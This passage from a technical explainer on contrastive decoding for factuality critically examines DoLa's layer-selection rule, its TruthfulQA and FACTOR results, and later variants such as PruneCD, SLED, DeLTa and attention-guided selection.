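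In the illustration that Chuang and colleagues give of the Washington question, "Seattle" stays probable at every depth while "Olympia" rises from the lower layers to the higher ones. The following invented numbers have that pattern:

| Layer | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane | Divergence from final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.096 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.039 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
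| Final | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

DoLa chooses layer 20. All three cities pass the mask, whose cutoff is 0.05. Dividing the final probabilities by those at layer 20 gives 1 for Seattle, 4 for Olympia and 0.25 for Spokane, and the softmax turns these ratios into probabilities of 0.19, 0.76 and 0.05. Greedy decoding from the final layer would have written "Seattle", but with DoLa it writes "Olympia".

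Chuang and colleagues choose the most distant layer because a large distance means the model changed its prediction substantially after that layer. They expect such a change to be more likely to contain factual knowledge the early layer lacked. But a late change towards a wrong answer would produce an equally large divergence, and the subtraction would amplify it just as strongly.

DoLa has no contrast strength $\beta$. It subtracts the early layer at full weight and ranks the tokens that pass the mask by the ratio alone, as the weighted formula does when $\beta$ is very large. If the final layer gives one token 0.50 and another 0.06, both pass the mask, and the second can then win on the ratio despite its much lower probability. In the earlier example, the ratio favoured a wrong answer over one the expert clearly preferred, but the weighted formula still chose the right answer at $\beta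 = 0.5$. If an early layer gave the same probabilities as that amateur, DoLa would choose the wrong answer.

### Why late changes might be facts

The argument for DoLa rests on an observation about LLaMA-7B. Chuang and colleagues asked the model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year, and measured the divergence between the final layer and every second earlier layer. For the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence was still very high in the upper layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was very small from the middle layers onwards. They concluded that the model chooses easy words by its middle layers and may still be adding factual knowledge in its last few.

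The researchers then checked the pattern on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a data set in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. They recorded, at every token, which earlier layer's next-token predictions differed most from the final layer's.

| Furthest layer | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word embedding, before any layer has run) | 35.6% | 75.6% |
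| 2 to 20 | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 22 to 30 | 57.6% | 21.6% |

Names do behave differently. For a quarter of the name tokens, the furthest layer was layer 30, the last candidate, so the prediction must have shifted a lot in the final two layers. But for more than a third of them, the furthest layer was the embedding layer, as it was for most ordinary words. Chuang and colleagues also note that the results contain some noise because the text came from the data set, not the model. LLaMA may have been about to predict an ordinary word where a name came next, or the reverse.

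More importantly, this measurement does not show whether the prediction moved towards the correct name. Names are harder to predict than function words even when they don't state a fact, so a character's name in a novel might show the same late changes. The data therefore support the claim that predictions for names settle later than those for other words, but they don't establish whether the late change reflects knowledge.

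The other support comes from earlier research on where transformers store information. Chuang and colleagues cite studies that found grammatical information in the lower layers of BERT and "knowledge neurons" in its topmost ones. BERT is an older Google model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. They also cite work that altered facts in a text-generating model by editing particular feed-forward layers, and they acknowledge that this research points to middle layers as well as top ones. If a fact enters in the middle of the network, a contrast with a layer above that point would not capture the change.

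### What DoLa gained on TruthfulQA

On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points in all four LLaMA models. With 817 questions, the standard error of such a percentage is below two points, so chance cannot easily explain these gains.

They can come from fewer false answers or from fewer uninformative ones, such as "I have no comment". The separate rates in *DoLa* make it possible to split each gain between the two:

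| Model | Plain | DoLa | Gain in points | From fewer false answers | From fewer true but uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9% | 40.8% | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4% | 44.6% | 12.2 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% | 49.1% | 17.4 | −6.1 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8% | 49.2% | 14.4 | 4.1 | 10.3 |

In the two smaller models, most of the gain in the combined score came from false answers, which became 10 to 12 points rarer. The largest gain, at 33B, came from fewer refusals, as "I have no comment" dropped from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%. The truthful rate at that size fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, although Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa "consistently enhances truthful scores". At 65B, refusals fell from 19.1% to 4.8%, and more than two thirds of the gain came from the decline in uninformative answers.

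Answers from the 33B model show both effects. Plain LLaMA dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, and with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. The plain model named the seeds as the hottest part of a chili pepper, while DoLa correctly named the placenta and pith. DoLa was designed for such cases, where a familiar wrong answer competes with a less familiar right one. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the plain model declined to comment, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

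The multiple-choice results are less uniform. MC3 rose by 10 to 14 points and MC2 by 13 to 23. But MC1, which is based only on the best true answer, rose clearly only in the 7B model, from 25.6% to 32.2%. It changed by about one point or less in the other three models, falling at 33B. Part of the rise in MC2 may come from a wider spread of scores, but the rise in MC3 shows that the order of the answers also changed.

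The change in ranking may not reflect better knowledge, because two details of the scoring can also move answers up or down. Chuang and colleagues gave masked tokens a score of −1,000, since a score of minus infinity would have made the total minus infinity for any answer containing one. Typical log ratios are a few units in size, so one masked token outweighs everything else in an answer. They also left out the final softmax in this test, so a token's score can be positive. An extra token therefore doesn't always lower an answer's total, and longer answers lose much of their usual disadvantage.

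### FACTOR, and the comparison with other methods

On FACTOR, Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with the plain models and with two-model contrast, using LLaMA-7B as the amateur. The scores are percentages of correct choices:

| Model | News: plain | News: two-model | News: DoLa | Wiki: plain | Wiki: two-model | Wiki: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | n/a | 62.0 | 58.6 | n/a | 62.2 |
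| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 72.4 |

DoLa scored higher than the plain model in all eight comparisons, by between 0.2 and 3.7 points. The accompanying text reports gains of 2 to 4%, but half of the gains are below two points. On the encyclopedia passages, the gain shrinks as the models grow, from 3.6 points at 7B and 13B to 0.8 at 33B and 0.2 at 65B. On the news passages, it does not decline steadily with model size.

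The best candidate layers in validation also differed between the benchmarks, coming from the lowest part of the network for FACTOR and the highest for TruthfulQA. Chuang and colleagues attribute this difference to FACTOR's long endings, in which most tokens are not facts. A contrast with a low layer covers nearly everything the model computes, including grammar and topic, so it is harder to explain both results by knowledge that emerges in the last few layers.

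Two-model contrast did worse than DoLa on FACTOR in five of six comparisons. On open-ended TruthfulQA, it was truthful more often than DoLa at all three model sizes, which makes it the better method for users who would rather get no answer than a false one. At 33B, 81.5% of its answers were truthful, against 56.4% for DoLa. But it replied "I have no comment" to 62.7% of the questions, which lowered its combined score to 36.7%, compared with DoLa's 49.1%. At 13B, the combined scores were almost equal, at 44.4% for two-model contrast and 44.6% for DoLa.

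Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals come from the choice of amateur. The prompt tells the model when to answer "I have no comment", and a 33B model follows instructions better than a 7B one, so subtracting the smaller model makes the phrase more likely. This is a plausible example of contrast amplifying a skill other than factual recall. The comparison also put two-model contrast at a disadvantage, because the amateur was large relative to its experts. The 7B amateur is about half the size of the 13B expert and a ninth the size of the 65B one, while Li and colleagues' amateur for OPT-13B was a hundredth the size of its expert. Chuang and colleagues report no test with a smaller amateur on TruthfulQA or FACTOR.

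The other method compared with DoLa, inference-time intervention, shifts a model's internal activations during generation, in directions learned from TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false. On LLaMA-7B, the only size in the comparison, it beat DoLa on the combined score (43.5% to 40.8%) and the truthful rate (49.1% to 42.1%), but trailed on MC1 (25.9% to 32.2%). DoLa used TruthfulQA questions only to choose its range of layers, so its combined score, within three points of a method trained on labelled answers, is respectable.

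To test whether the effect was specific to LLaMA, Chuang and colleagues also tried DoLa on MosaicML's MPT-7B. It raised the model's combined TruthfulQA score from 26.6% to 46.0%, a larger gain than for any LLaMA model, and its truthful rate from 37.3% to 53.4%. The FACTOR gains were 1.1 points on news and 3.3 on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the TruthfulQA effect extends beyond one model family, at least among models of that generation.

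### Where the method stops working

GPT-2 Medium, the model in which Gera and colleagues had seen more hallucination, did much worse with DoLa. Its MC3 score fell from 20.0% to 16.4%, and its FACTOR scores fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four endings. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models store too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

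That would explain a lack of improvement, but scores below chance mean the contrast was steering the model towards false endings. Poor readings of the early layers may also have contributed. Gera and colleagues had trained heads for GPT-2's intermediate layers, while DoLa applies the final layer's head to earlier layers it was never trained to read. The test does not separate the effect of a small model from that of poor readings.

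Chuang and colleagues list further limits. They did not combine DoLa with training on human feedback, which is used for most chatbots, or with fine-tuning on labelled facts. DoLa also does not use outside documents, so it cannot correct falsehoods the model learned in training, and it may raise the probability of those that become likely only in the upper layers.

DoLa sometimes makes answers less relevant rather than less accurate. In a comparison of chatbot answers to a set of general questions, GPT-4 rated DoLa's better overall than the plain model's, most clearly for the 13B and 33B models. Where DoLa's answer lost, Chuang and colleagues noticed that it tended to add factual detail that was less relevant to the question than the plain model's answer.

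### Using DoLa in practice

Hugging Face added DoLa to its widely used Transformers library with Chuang's help, but later removed it. According to *pypi transformers 4.56.0*, a copy of the release notes from 2025, the developers had moved DoLa and contrastive search to separate repositories some versions earlier, and then deleted both from the library.

By mid-2026, DoLa was still available, but as an add-on to Hugging Face's Transformers library. It requires version 4.56 or later. Users must name the DoLa repository when generating text and give permission to run code downloaded from it. They can select the lower or upper layers as candidates or list particular ones. Hugging Face advises against using DoLa with small models such as GPT-2.

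Hugging Face's DoLa code measures the distance between layers with the two KL divergences reversed, going from the average to each layer, so the result is not exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence and can in principle select a different layer. The code also applies the output head to the early hidden states without the normalisation that the final state receives. Sun left out the same step and found nearly uniform distributions in the lower half of Llama 3. When the chosen layer's distribution is that flat, DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding.

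Other software offers less support for DoLa. In *DoLA and SLED decoding strategies*, gkatenin asked the developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, to add DoLa and a related method, and explained that the standard generation function does not provide the intermediate layer outputs (hidden states) they need. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, has been able to save hidden states since version 0.18.0, according to Schmitt-Ulms in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* lists two uses for this feature, training other models and analysing internals afterwards. DoLa needs the hidden states while the model is choosing the next token, so saving them for later is not enough.

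DoLa requires access to the model's weights. Two-model contrast needs only the next-token probabilities of both models, but DoLa also needs hidden states from inside the network and the output head that turns them into scores. A company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only the finished text and perhaps the probabilities of a few top tokens, so its customers cannot run DoLa, although the company could run it on its own servers.

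## Which earlier layer to subtract, and later changes to the method

DoLa's divergence rule chooses only among the layers of one bucket, a range of consecutive layers that the user selects beforehand by testing each range on validation questions. In tests by Chuang and colleagues, a single fixed layer often did as well as or better than choosing the layer anew for every token, which they present as a strength of the method. Researchers later found that the rule picks nearly the same layer every time, and that in at least one newer model this layer carries almost no information.

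### Buckets, fixed layers and random layers

Chuang and colleagues divided the layers of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B into two buckets, LLaMA-33B's into three and LLaMA-65B's into four. Finding the best bucket therefore takes two to four validation runs. Only even-numbered layers are candidates, and the lowest bucket includes layer 0, the word embedding.

At all four model sizes, high layers worked best on TruthfulQA and low layers on FACTOR. The lowest bucket also worked best on GSM8K, and the researchers then used it for StrategyQA. For MPT-7B, layers 24 to 30 were best on TruthfulQA and layers 2 to 6 on the other tests. Someone with a new kind of question therefore cannot know in advance which end of the network to use. On TruthfulQA, though, a poor choice lowers scores only slightly. With every even-numbered layer as a candidate, MC3 was 31 to 32%, compared with 32 to 35% for the best bucket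 and 19 to 24% for the plain models. Subtracting the embedding layer alone gave almost the same scores.

The researchers also tried doing without the divergence rule. In this version, they subtracted one fixed layer throughout, the one that had scored best in validation. The table gives the score with the fixed layer first and the score with the dynamic rule second:

| Model | TruthfulQA (MC2) | FACTOR Wiki | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
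|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 68.3 / 63.8 | 62.7 / 62.2 | 62.8 / 64.1 | 10.2 / 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 66.9 / 64.9 | 65.8 / 66.2 | 67.4 / 67.6 | 19.5 / 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 61.9 / 62.3 | 71.3 / 70.3 | 70.2 / 72.1 | 33.7 / 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 / 64.6 | 73.5 / 72.4 | 72.1 / 72.9 | 51.8 / 54.0 |

For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the fixed layer was layer 30, which beat the dynamic rule by 4.5 points on MC2 and by 8 points on MC3 (40.0% against 32.1%). Fixed layers also did better in seven of the eight FACTOR comparisons, including those on news passages. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, the dynamic rule did better in all eight comparisons except LLaMA-13B on GSM8K.

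Chuang and colleagues prefer the dynamic rule because the best fixed layer depends on the validation questions. For LLaMA-7B, it was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another. On TruthfulQA, they chose a layer separately for each half of the questions, and got layers 50 and 38 for LLaMA-33B and layers 36 and 72 for LLaMA-65B. Testing every candidate layer also takes 16 to 40 runs.

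In the two smaller models, both halves gave the same layer, the last candidate before the final layer. This was layer 30 of 32 in one model and layer 38 of 40 in the other. This result fits poorly with the argument for the divergence rule, which implies that a layer only two steps from the end should usually be a poor choice.

Chuang and colleagues also tested a random choice of layer on FACTOR:

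| Model | News: plain | News: random | News: DoLa | Wiki: plain | Wiki: random | Wiki: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

DoLa says that random selection was worse than no contrast at all, which is true of the three larger models but not of LLaMA-7B, and takes this as evidence for the divergence rule. However, fixed layers beat random ones in every case and usually beat the divergence rule too, so the benefit may come from using the same layer for every token. FACTOR compares four endings by the sums of their token scores. If the method subtracts layer 2 from one token and layer 14 from the next, differences between those layers add noise to each sum, and the noise varies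 from ending to ending.

### A dynamic rule that rarely moves

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that DoLa, applied to LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, selected layer 16, the first in the bucket, in over 80% of cases. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model tuned to follow instructions. DoLa consistently selected layer 16 when the bucket was the upper half of the network and layer 0 when it was the lower half. In the paper's examples, this happened both for tokens in names such as "Alexander Graham Bell" and for ordinary words.

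This is probably because predictions tend to approach the final one as each layer adds its contribution, so the greatest distance is usually at the bottom of the range the user allows. But for 58% of the name tokens in Chuang and colleagues' count, the layer furthest from the final prediction was between 22 and 30, so the rule would not have chosen layer 16. Its choice may therefore vary more on names than the overall figure for TruthfulQA suggests, at least in the older model.

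If DoLa nearly always selects the lowest layer in its candidate bucket, comparing dynamic with fixed selection mostly means comparing two fixed layers. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, these are layers 16 and 30, and subtracting layer 30 works better.

### When the early layer is nearly uniform

Yu and colleagues also measured how much information the selected layer contains. They used entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

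which is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the full Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model had an average entropy of 1.37. That is as uncertain as an even choice among four tokens. The early layer's average was 11.75. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\log 128{,}256 = 11.76$. The early layer was almost as uncertain as an even choice among the whole vocabulary. On average, fewer than one of its 25 most likely tokens was also among the full model's top 25.

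Subtracting an exactly uniform distribution does nothing to the order of the tokens. Each early probability is $1/V$, so the contrastive score of a token that passes the mask is

$$\log q_N(i) - \log \frac{1}{V} = \log q_N(i) + \log V.$$

Every token gains the same constant. The final softmax cancels it:

$$p(i) = \frac{V q_N(i)}{\sum_{j \in \text{mask}} V q_N(j)} = \frac{q_N(i)}{\sum_{j \in \text{mask}} q_N(j)},$$

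where the sums run over the tokens that pass the mask. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same token as it would without DoLa. Sampling draws from the ordinary probabilities after the mask has removed the unlikely tokens, which is another version of the truncation that top-p sampling performs.

The measured distribution is only nearly uniform, and a high entropy does not prove that the early layer treats all plausible tokens alike. One token could have 300 times the uniform probability and lower the entropy by only about 0.01. A more direct check is to compare two tokens. The subtraction puts B ahead of A, which the final layer prefers, only if

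$$\log \frac{q_N(A)}{q_N(B)} < \log \frac{q_M(A)}{q_M(B)}.$$

In the example that Yu and colleagues plot, even the highest early logits are below 0.3. If token A has an early logit of 0.3 and token B has one of zero, the subtraction reverses their order only when A is less than 1.35 times as likely as B in the final layer. "Seattle", with a probability of 0.57, would stay ahead of "Olympia" at 0.35. Subtracting a layer this flat can therefore reorder only tokens with similar final probabilities, which is not enough to correct an error the model makes with any confidence.

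The constant can still matter when another step follows the subtraction. Multiple-choice scoring is one case, because Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax on TruthfulQA. With a uniform early layer, an answer of $T$ tokens whose ordinary log-probability is $s(a)$ would then score

$$s(a) + T \log V,$$

provided all its tokens pass the mask. For Llama 3.1, that is a bonus of 11.76 per token. A three-token answer with a log-probability of −1.02 would score 34.3, and a seven-token answer with −1.56 would score 80.8. The longer answer would win by a wide margin although the model finds it less likely, and the early layer would have contributed no knowledge at all.

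The effect of a repetition penalty also depends on the scores it is applied to. Chuang and colleagues used a penalty of 1.2, and the usual implementation divides a positive score by that number if the token has already appeared. When the penalty is applied after the subtraction, a repeated token that the model is almost certain of has its score cut from about 11.8 to 9.8, which makes it seven times less likely relative to new tokens. The same penalty would hardly change log-probabilities near zero. This may be why Yu and colleagues recorded different answers from DoLa and greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 even though the early layer's distribution was so flat.

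Some of the flatness may come from the software. Yu and colleagues ran DoLa on the generation tasks with Hugging Face's code, which doesn't normalise early hidden states, and Sun's measurements didn't either. Repeating the entropy measurement with normalisation would show how much information the layer has. The result also concerns one newer model. In the original LLaMA-7B, the choice of layer did matter, as the large difference between layers 16 and 30 on TruthfulQA shows.

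### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's subtraction and change only how it picks the early layer. They look at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head's weights add up to one. Averaging over the heads gives one distribution over the earlier tokens for each layer, and the researchers tried three ways of using it:

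- Attention-JSD picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.
- Attention-Entropy-Max picks the layer that spreads its attention most widely.
- Attention-Entropy-Min picks the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest tokens.

Their MC3 scores on TruthfulQA were as follows:

| Model | Plain | DoLa | Attention-JSD | Entropy-Max | Entropy-Min |
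|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 |

The clearest gain was on LLaMA-7B, where Entropy-Min scored six points higher than DoLa. Attention-JSD mostly selected layer 16, as DoLa did, but Entropy-Min spread its choices over layers 22 to 30. Chuang and colleagues had already found that layers near the end work better for this model and test. In their runs, always using layer 30 gave an MC3 score nearly eight points above DoLa's, so the attention signal may help mainly by moving the choice to later layers. Sakai and colleagues did not compare their methods with a fixed layer.

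They also tried selecting layers with a single attention head. Head 6 of LLaMA-7B reached an MC3 of 38.4% and was the best of the 32 heads on three of five random sets of 100 questions. All of these questions came from TruthfulQA, so it's unclear whether the head is useful elsewhere. On FACTOR, no rule was clearly best. For example, Entropy-Min beat DoLa by two points for LLaMA-33B on news but lost by two for Gemma-7B.

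In the last two rows of the table, for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all four rules gave the same MC1, MC2 and MC3 to within 0.2 points, even though DoLa chose from the lower half of the network and Attention-JSD from the upper half. Every rule raised MC1 and MC3 by about four points and MC2 by about eight. If the choice of layer makes no difference, the gain probably comes from something the four versions share, such as the mask or the way they add up token scores. Nearly uniform early layers would produce this pattern.

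### PruneCD and other ways to weaken the whole model

Yu and colleagues argue that an early exit gives flat predictions because it skips the upper layers, which normally sharpen probabilities formed lower down. PruneCD keeps those layers and removes a few others instead. The amateur is still a version of the same model, but its hidden state passes through the end of the network before reaching the output head. To build and use this amateur, the method works as follows:

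1. Find the half of the layers whose removal does the least damage to the model's prediction of ordinary web text. A false date or name usually leaves a sentence fluent, so Yu and colleagues look for factual knowledge among layers that fluency does not depend on.
2. Remove each of these layers in turn and measure the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA.
3. Select the few layers whose removal lowers MC1 most.
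4. During generation, run the full model and the pruned one side by side, and mask out implausible tokens as usual.
5. Give each remaining token the score $\log p_e(i) - \lambda \log p_a(i)$.

One configuration for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct removed layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. Testing every set of four layers out of 32 would take 35,960 runs, while testing layers one at a time takes at most 32. However, testing them individually doesn't account for interactions, since the model may be able to do without either of two layers but not both.

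The weight $\lambda$ is another way of writing the contrast strength. Dividing the weighted score from the two-model version by $1+\beta$ leaves the order of tokens unchanged and gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

Yu and colleagues used $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 for most question-answering tests, which corresponds to a mild $\beta$ of 0.11 to 0.43. On TruthfulQA, they used 1.0 to 1.5. A $\lambda$ of 1 is DoLa's full-weight subtraction, and a higher $\lambda$ gives the amateur more weight than the expert.

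The pruned model gives a more informative contrast. Its average entropy was 2.27, equivalent to an even choice among about ten tokens, and on average it shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. When an amateur model ranks many of the same tokens highly, its scores can help distinguish between them.

The largest reported gain is on open-ended TruthfulQA, where PruneCD raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's combined score from 37.3% to 79.0%. Most of this came from informativeness, which rose from 42.0% to 85.2%, while the truthful rate rose from 88.9% to 92.8%. Yu and colleagues explain that the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then added a sentence about why it was uncertain. These answers counted as both truthful and informative, while bare refusals did not count as informative. Explained refusals may be more useful than bare ones, but they don't show that the model recalled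 a fact.

Tests that require the model to produce a fact show much smaller gains:

| Model | TriviaQA: greedy | TriviaQA: PruneCD | Natural Questions: greedy | Natural Questions: PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0 | 67.5 | 37.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 53.4 | 30.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33.4 | 34.2 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 66.6 | 34.8 | 35.5 |

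All eight differences favour the method, but they are small. The standard error of a single score on TriviaQA's 11,313 questions is about 0.4 points, though a comparison on the same questions can be more precise. Yu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each test, and the gains were mostly smaller with one setting for all tests. Accuracy also rose on GSM8K, by three to five points in the Llama models. Results on multiple-choice TruthfulQA were less consistent. MC1 rose in all four models, but Mistral's MC2 fell from 65.1% to 60.4%.

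One of Yu and colleagues' examples of a corrected misconception is doubtful. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered "Japan" with greedy decoding. With PruneCD, it answered "California" and added that the Japanese origin was a myth. But Japanese bakers were selling folded crackers with paper fortunes in the nineteenth century, before the American version appeared.

*LayerCake* (2025) weakens the model by suppressing attention to punctuation in the early layers and to content words in the middle layers, where those tokens have the most influence. It uses the degraded predictions as the amateur. Wang and colleagues describe two related designs in their survey of decoding methods. DeCoRe masks the attention heads that retrieve information from the text and contrasts the resulting predictions with those of the intact model. SCMoE is for mixture-of-experts models, which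 send each token through only some of their sub-networks. It contrasts the predictions from a strong selection of sub-networks with those from a weak one. Like PruneCD, all three methods need no second model and let the weakened computation run to the end.

### Using the whole path through the layers

Several methods use how predictions change across many layers instead of choosing one early layer. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and uses it to adjust the next-token probabilities. It reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

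Fitting a line is closely related to subtraction, just as Chang and colleagues showed for model size instead of depth. A line through a token's logits at an early layer $M$ and the final layer $N$, extended to an imaginary layer $L$ beyond the end, predicts

$$z_N + \frac{L-N}{N-M}\,(z_N - z_M).$$

This is the weighted contrastive score with $\beta = (L-N)/(N-M)$. For a 32-layer model with layer 16 as the amateur, a contrast strength of 0.5 is equivalent to predicting the logits at a hypothetical layer 40. Using more than two layers makes the line depend less on any one of them. As with DoLa, the method would also raise the score of a wrong answer whose logit was increasing across the layers.

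In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) also extend the predictions past the last layer, but only for tokens they consider critical, and then contrast the result with a lower layer. They choose that layer by its entropy rather than its distance from the final layer, because they doubt the final layer is always the most reliable reference.

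SLED, short for "self logits evolution decoding", comes from a 2024 paper by Zhang, Juan and colleagues. It treats the difference between early and final logits as evidence about what the model knows. For each early layer, it checks how well the change in logits matches the change that a training step towards each candidate token would cause. Combining these matches over the layers gives a target distribution $p^*$. SLED then moves the final logits a short way towards the target:

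$$z' = z_N - \eta\,(q_N - p^*),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.40, and the target gives them 0.20 and 0.70. "Seattle" leads by 0.22 in logits, and the step reduces that lead by $0.6\eta$, so "Olympia" overtakes it once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.37. Since probabilities lie between zero and one, no logit can move by more than $\eta$. That protects SLED from the extreme ratios that make DoLa depend on its mask.

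Results for SLED are hard to compare because researchers have used different versions of the code. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes upgrading the earlier implementation for newer models after consulting SLED's inventors, then tuning its settings on GSM8K. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, found that SLED's scores did not reliably indicate which of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were good. However, they report an average negative log-probability of about −1,721 for its TriviaQA answers. The negative log of a probability cannot be below zero, so their test probably used unnormalised scores.

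END and Activation Decoding use entropy differently, to judge individual tokens. END, by Wu and colleagues (2025), is based on the observation that the probability of factual tokens tends to rise sharply from one layer to another. It computes an entropy from how each plausible token's probability changes across the layers, then uses that entropy to reweight the final probabilities. Activation Decoding, by Chen and colleagues (2024), is based on the finding that correct answers tend to have lower activation entropy in the intermediate layers, meaning that their activation is more concentrated. The user chooses the layer where entropy is measured and how strongly the method adjusts token probabilities.

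Yu and colleagues tested both END and Activation Decoding, writing their own version of END because no public code was available. On open-ended TruthfulQA, END raised the combined score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 37.3% to 41.4% and Activation Decoding raised it to 45.4%, but both lowered the truthful rate. On TriviaQA, END scored 67.1% and Activation Decoding 67.4%, compared with 67.0% for greedy decoding. Activation Decoding was within 0.1 points of PruneCD on TriviaQA, which tests recall, but more than 30 points behind it on open-ended TruthfulQA, so the choice between these methods made much less difference to recall.

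### Shared embeddings and other languages

Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into hidden states at the start and to turn hidden states into logits at the end. In such a model, layer 0 is useless as an amateur. The hidden state there is the embedding $e_x$ of the latest token $x$, and applying the output head gives token $i$ the logit

$$z_i = e_i \cdot e_x.$$

This is usually largest when $i$ is $x$ itself, so layer 0 "predicts" that the word that has just appeared will repeat. Subtracting this prediction does little except discourage repetition, but the divergence rule would tend to select layer 0 because its prediction is far from the final layer's.

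Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B, and Sakai and colleagues did the same for Llama-3.2-3B and the Gemma models. GPT-2 also shares its embeddings, but Chuang and colleagues mention the exclusion only for MPT-7B. If layer 0 was among the candidates in their GPT-2 test, it may have contributed to the scores below chance.

Excluding the layer is not always enough. With Gemma-2-2B, DoLa lowered accuracy on FACTOR from 67.7% to 46.5% for news and from 52.4% to 40.4% for encyclopedia passages, and all three attention-based rules lowered it too. Small size alone doesn't explain the losses, because Microsoft's Phi-2 is about the same size and gained four points on both sets of passages. Shared embeddings alone don't explain them either, because Llama-3.2-3B has them and gained five points on the encyclopedia passages. Whether a model suits the method seems to depend on something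 more specific than its size, and for now the only way to find out is to test each model.

Layer contrast can also fail when a model works in a language other than English. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that in multilingual reasoning the early and final layers may predict words in different languages. If the final layer's top candidates are two French words while the early layer favours English ones, the early layer may give both French words similarly low probabilities. The subtraction then raises both French words' scores by about the same amount, leaving the difference between them almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead skip selected layers and run the rest of the network, much as PruneCD does.

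### Learning when to contrast

All the methods so far apply their adjustment to every token or set its strength with a fixed formula. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small decision rule for choosing, at each token, whether to apply layer contrast or decode normally. This could avoid needless changes to grammar and to words the model already predicts well, but it requires training, and one of DoLa's main attractions is that it needs none.

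One of its StrategyQA examples asks whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. Blue has cerebral palsy, so the answer is yes. Greedy decoding and SLED both produced the correct statement that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but then the wrong conclusion that he could not take part. Either his disability was not recalled or it was not used in the reasoning. A rule for when to contrast can help here only if the missing fact, or the reasoning step that uses it, shows up in the difference between the layers.

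Researchers are still looking for better signals inside the model. *TRACE* (2026) uses evidence from several layers to correct the path of a prediction, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026) guides decoding with attribution signals, which estimate what contributed to a prediction.

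## Weak models made on purpose: trained or prompted to give false answers

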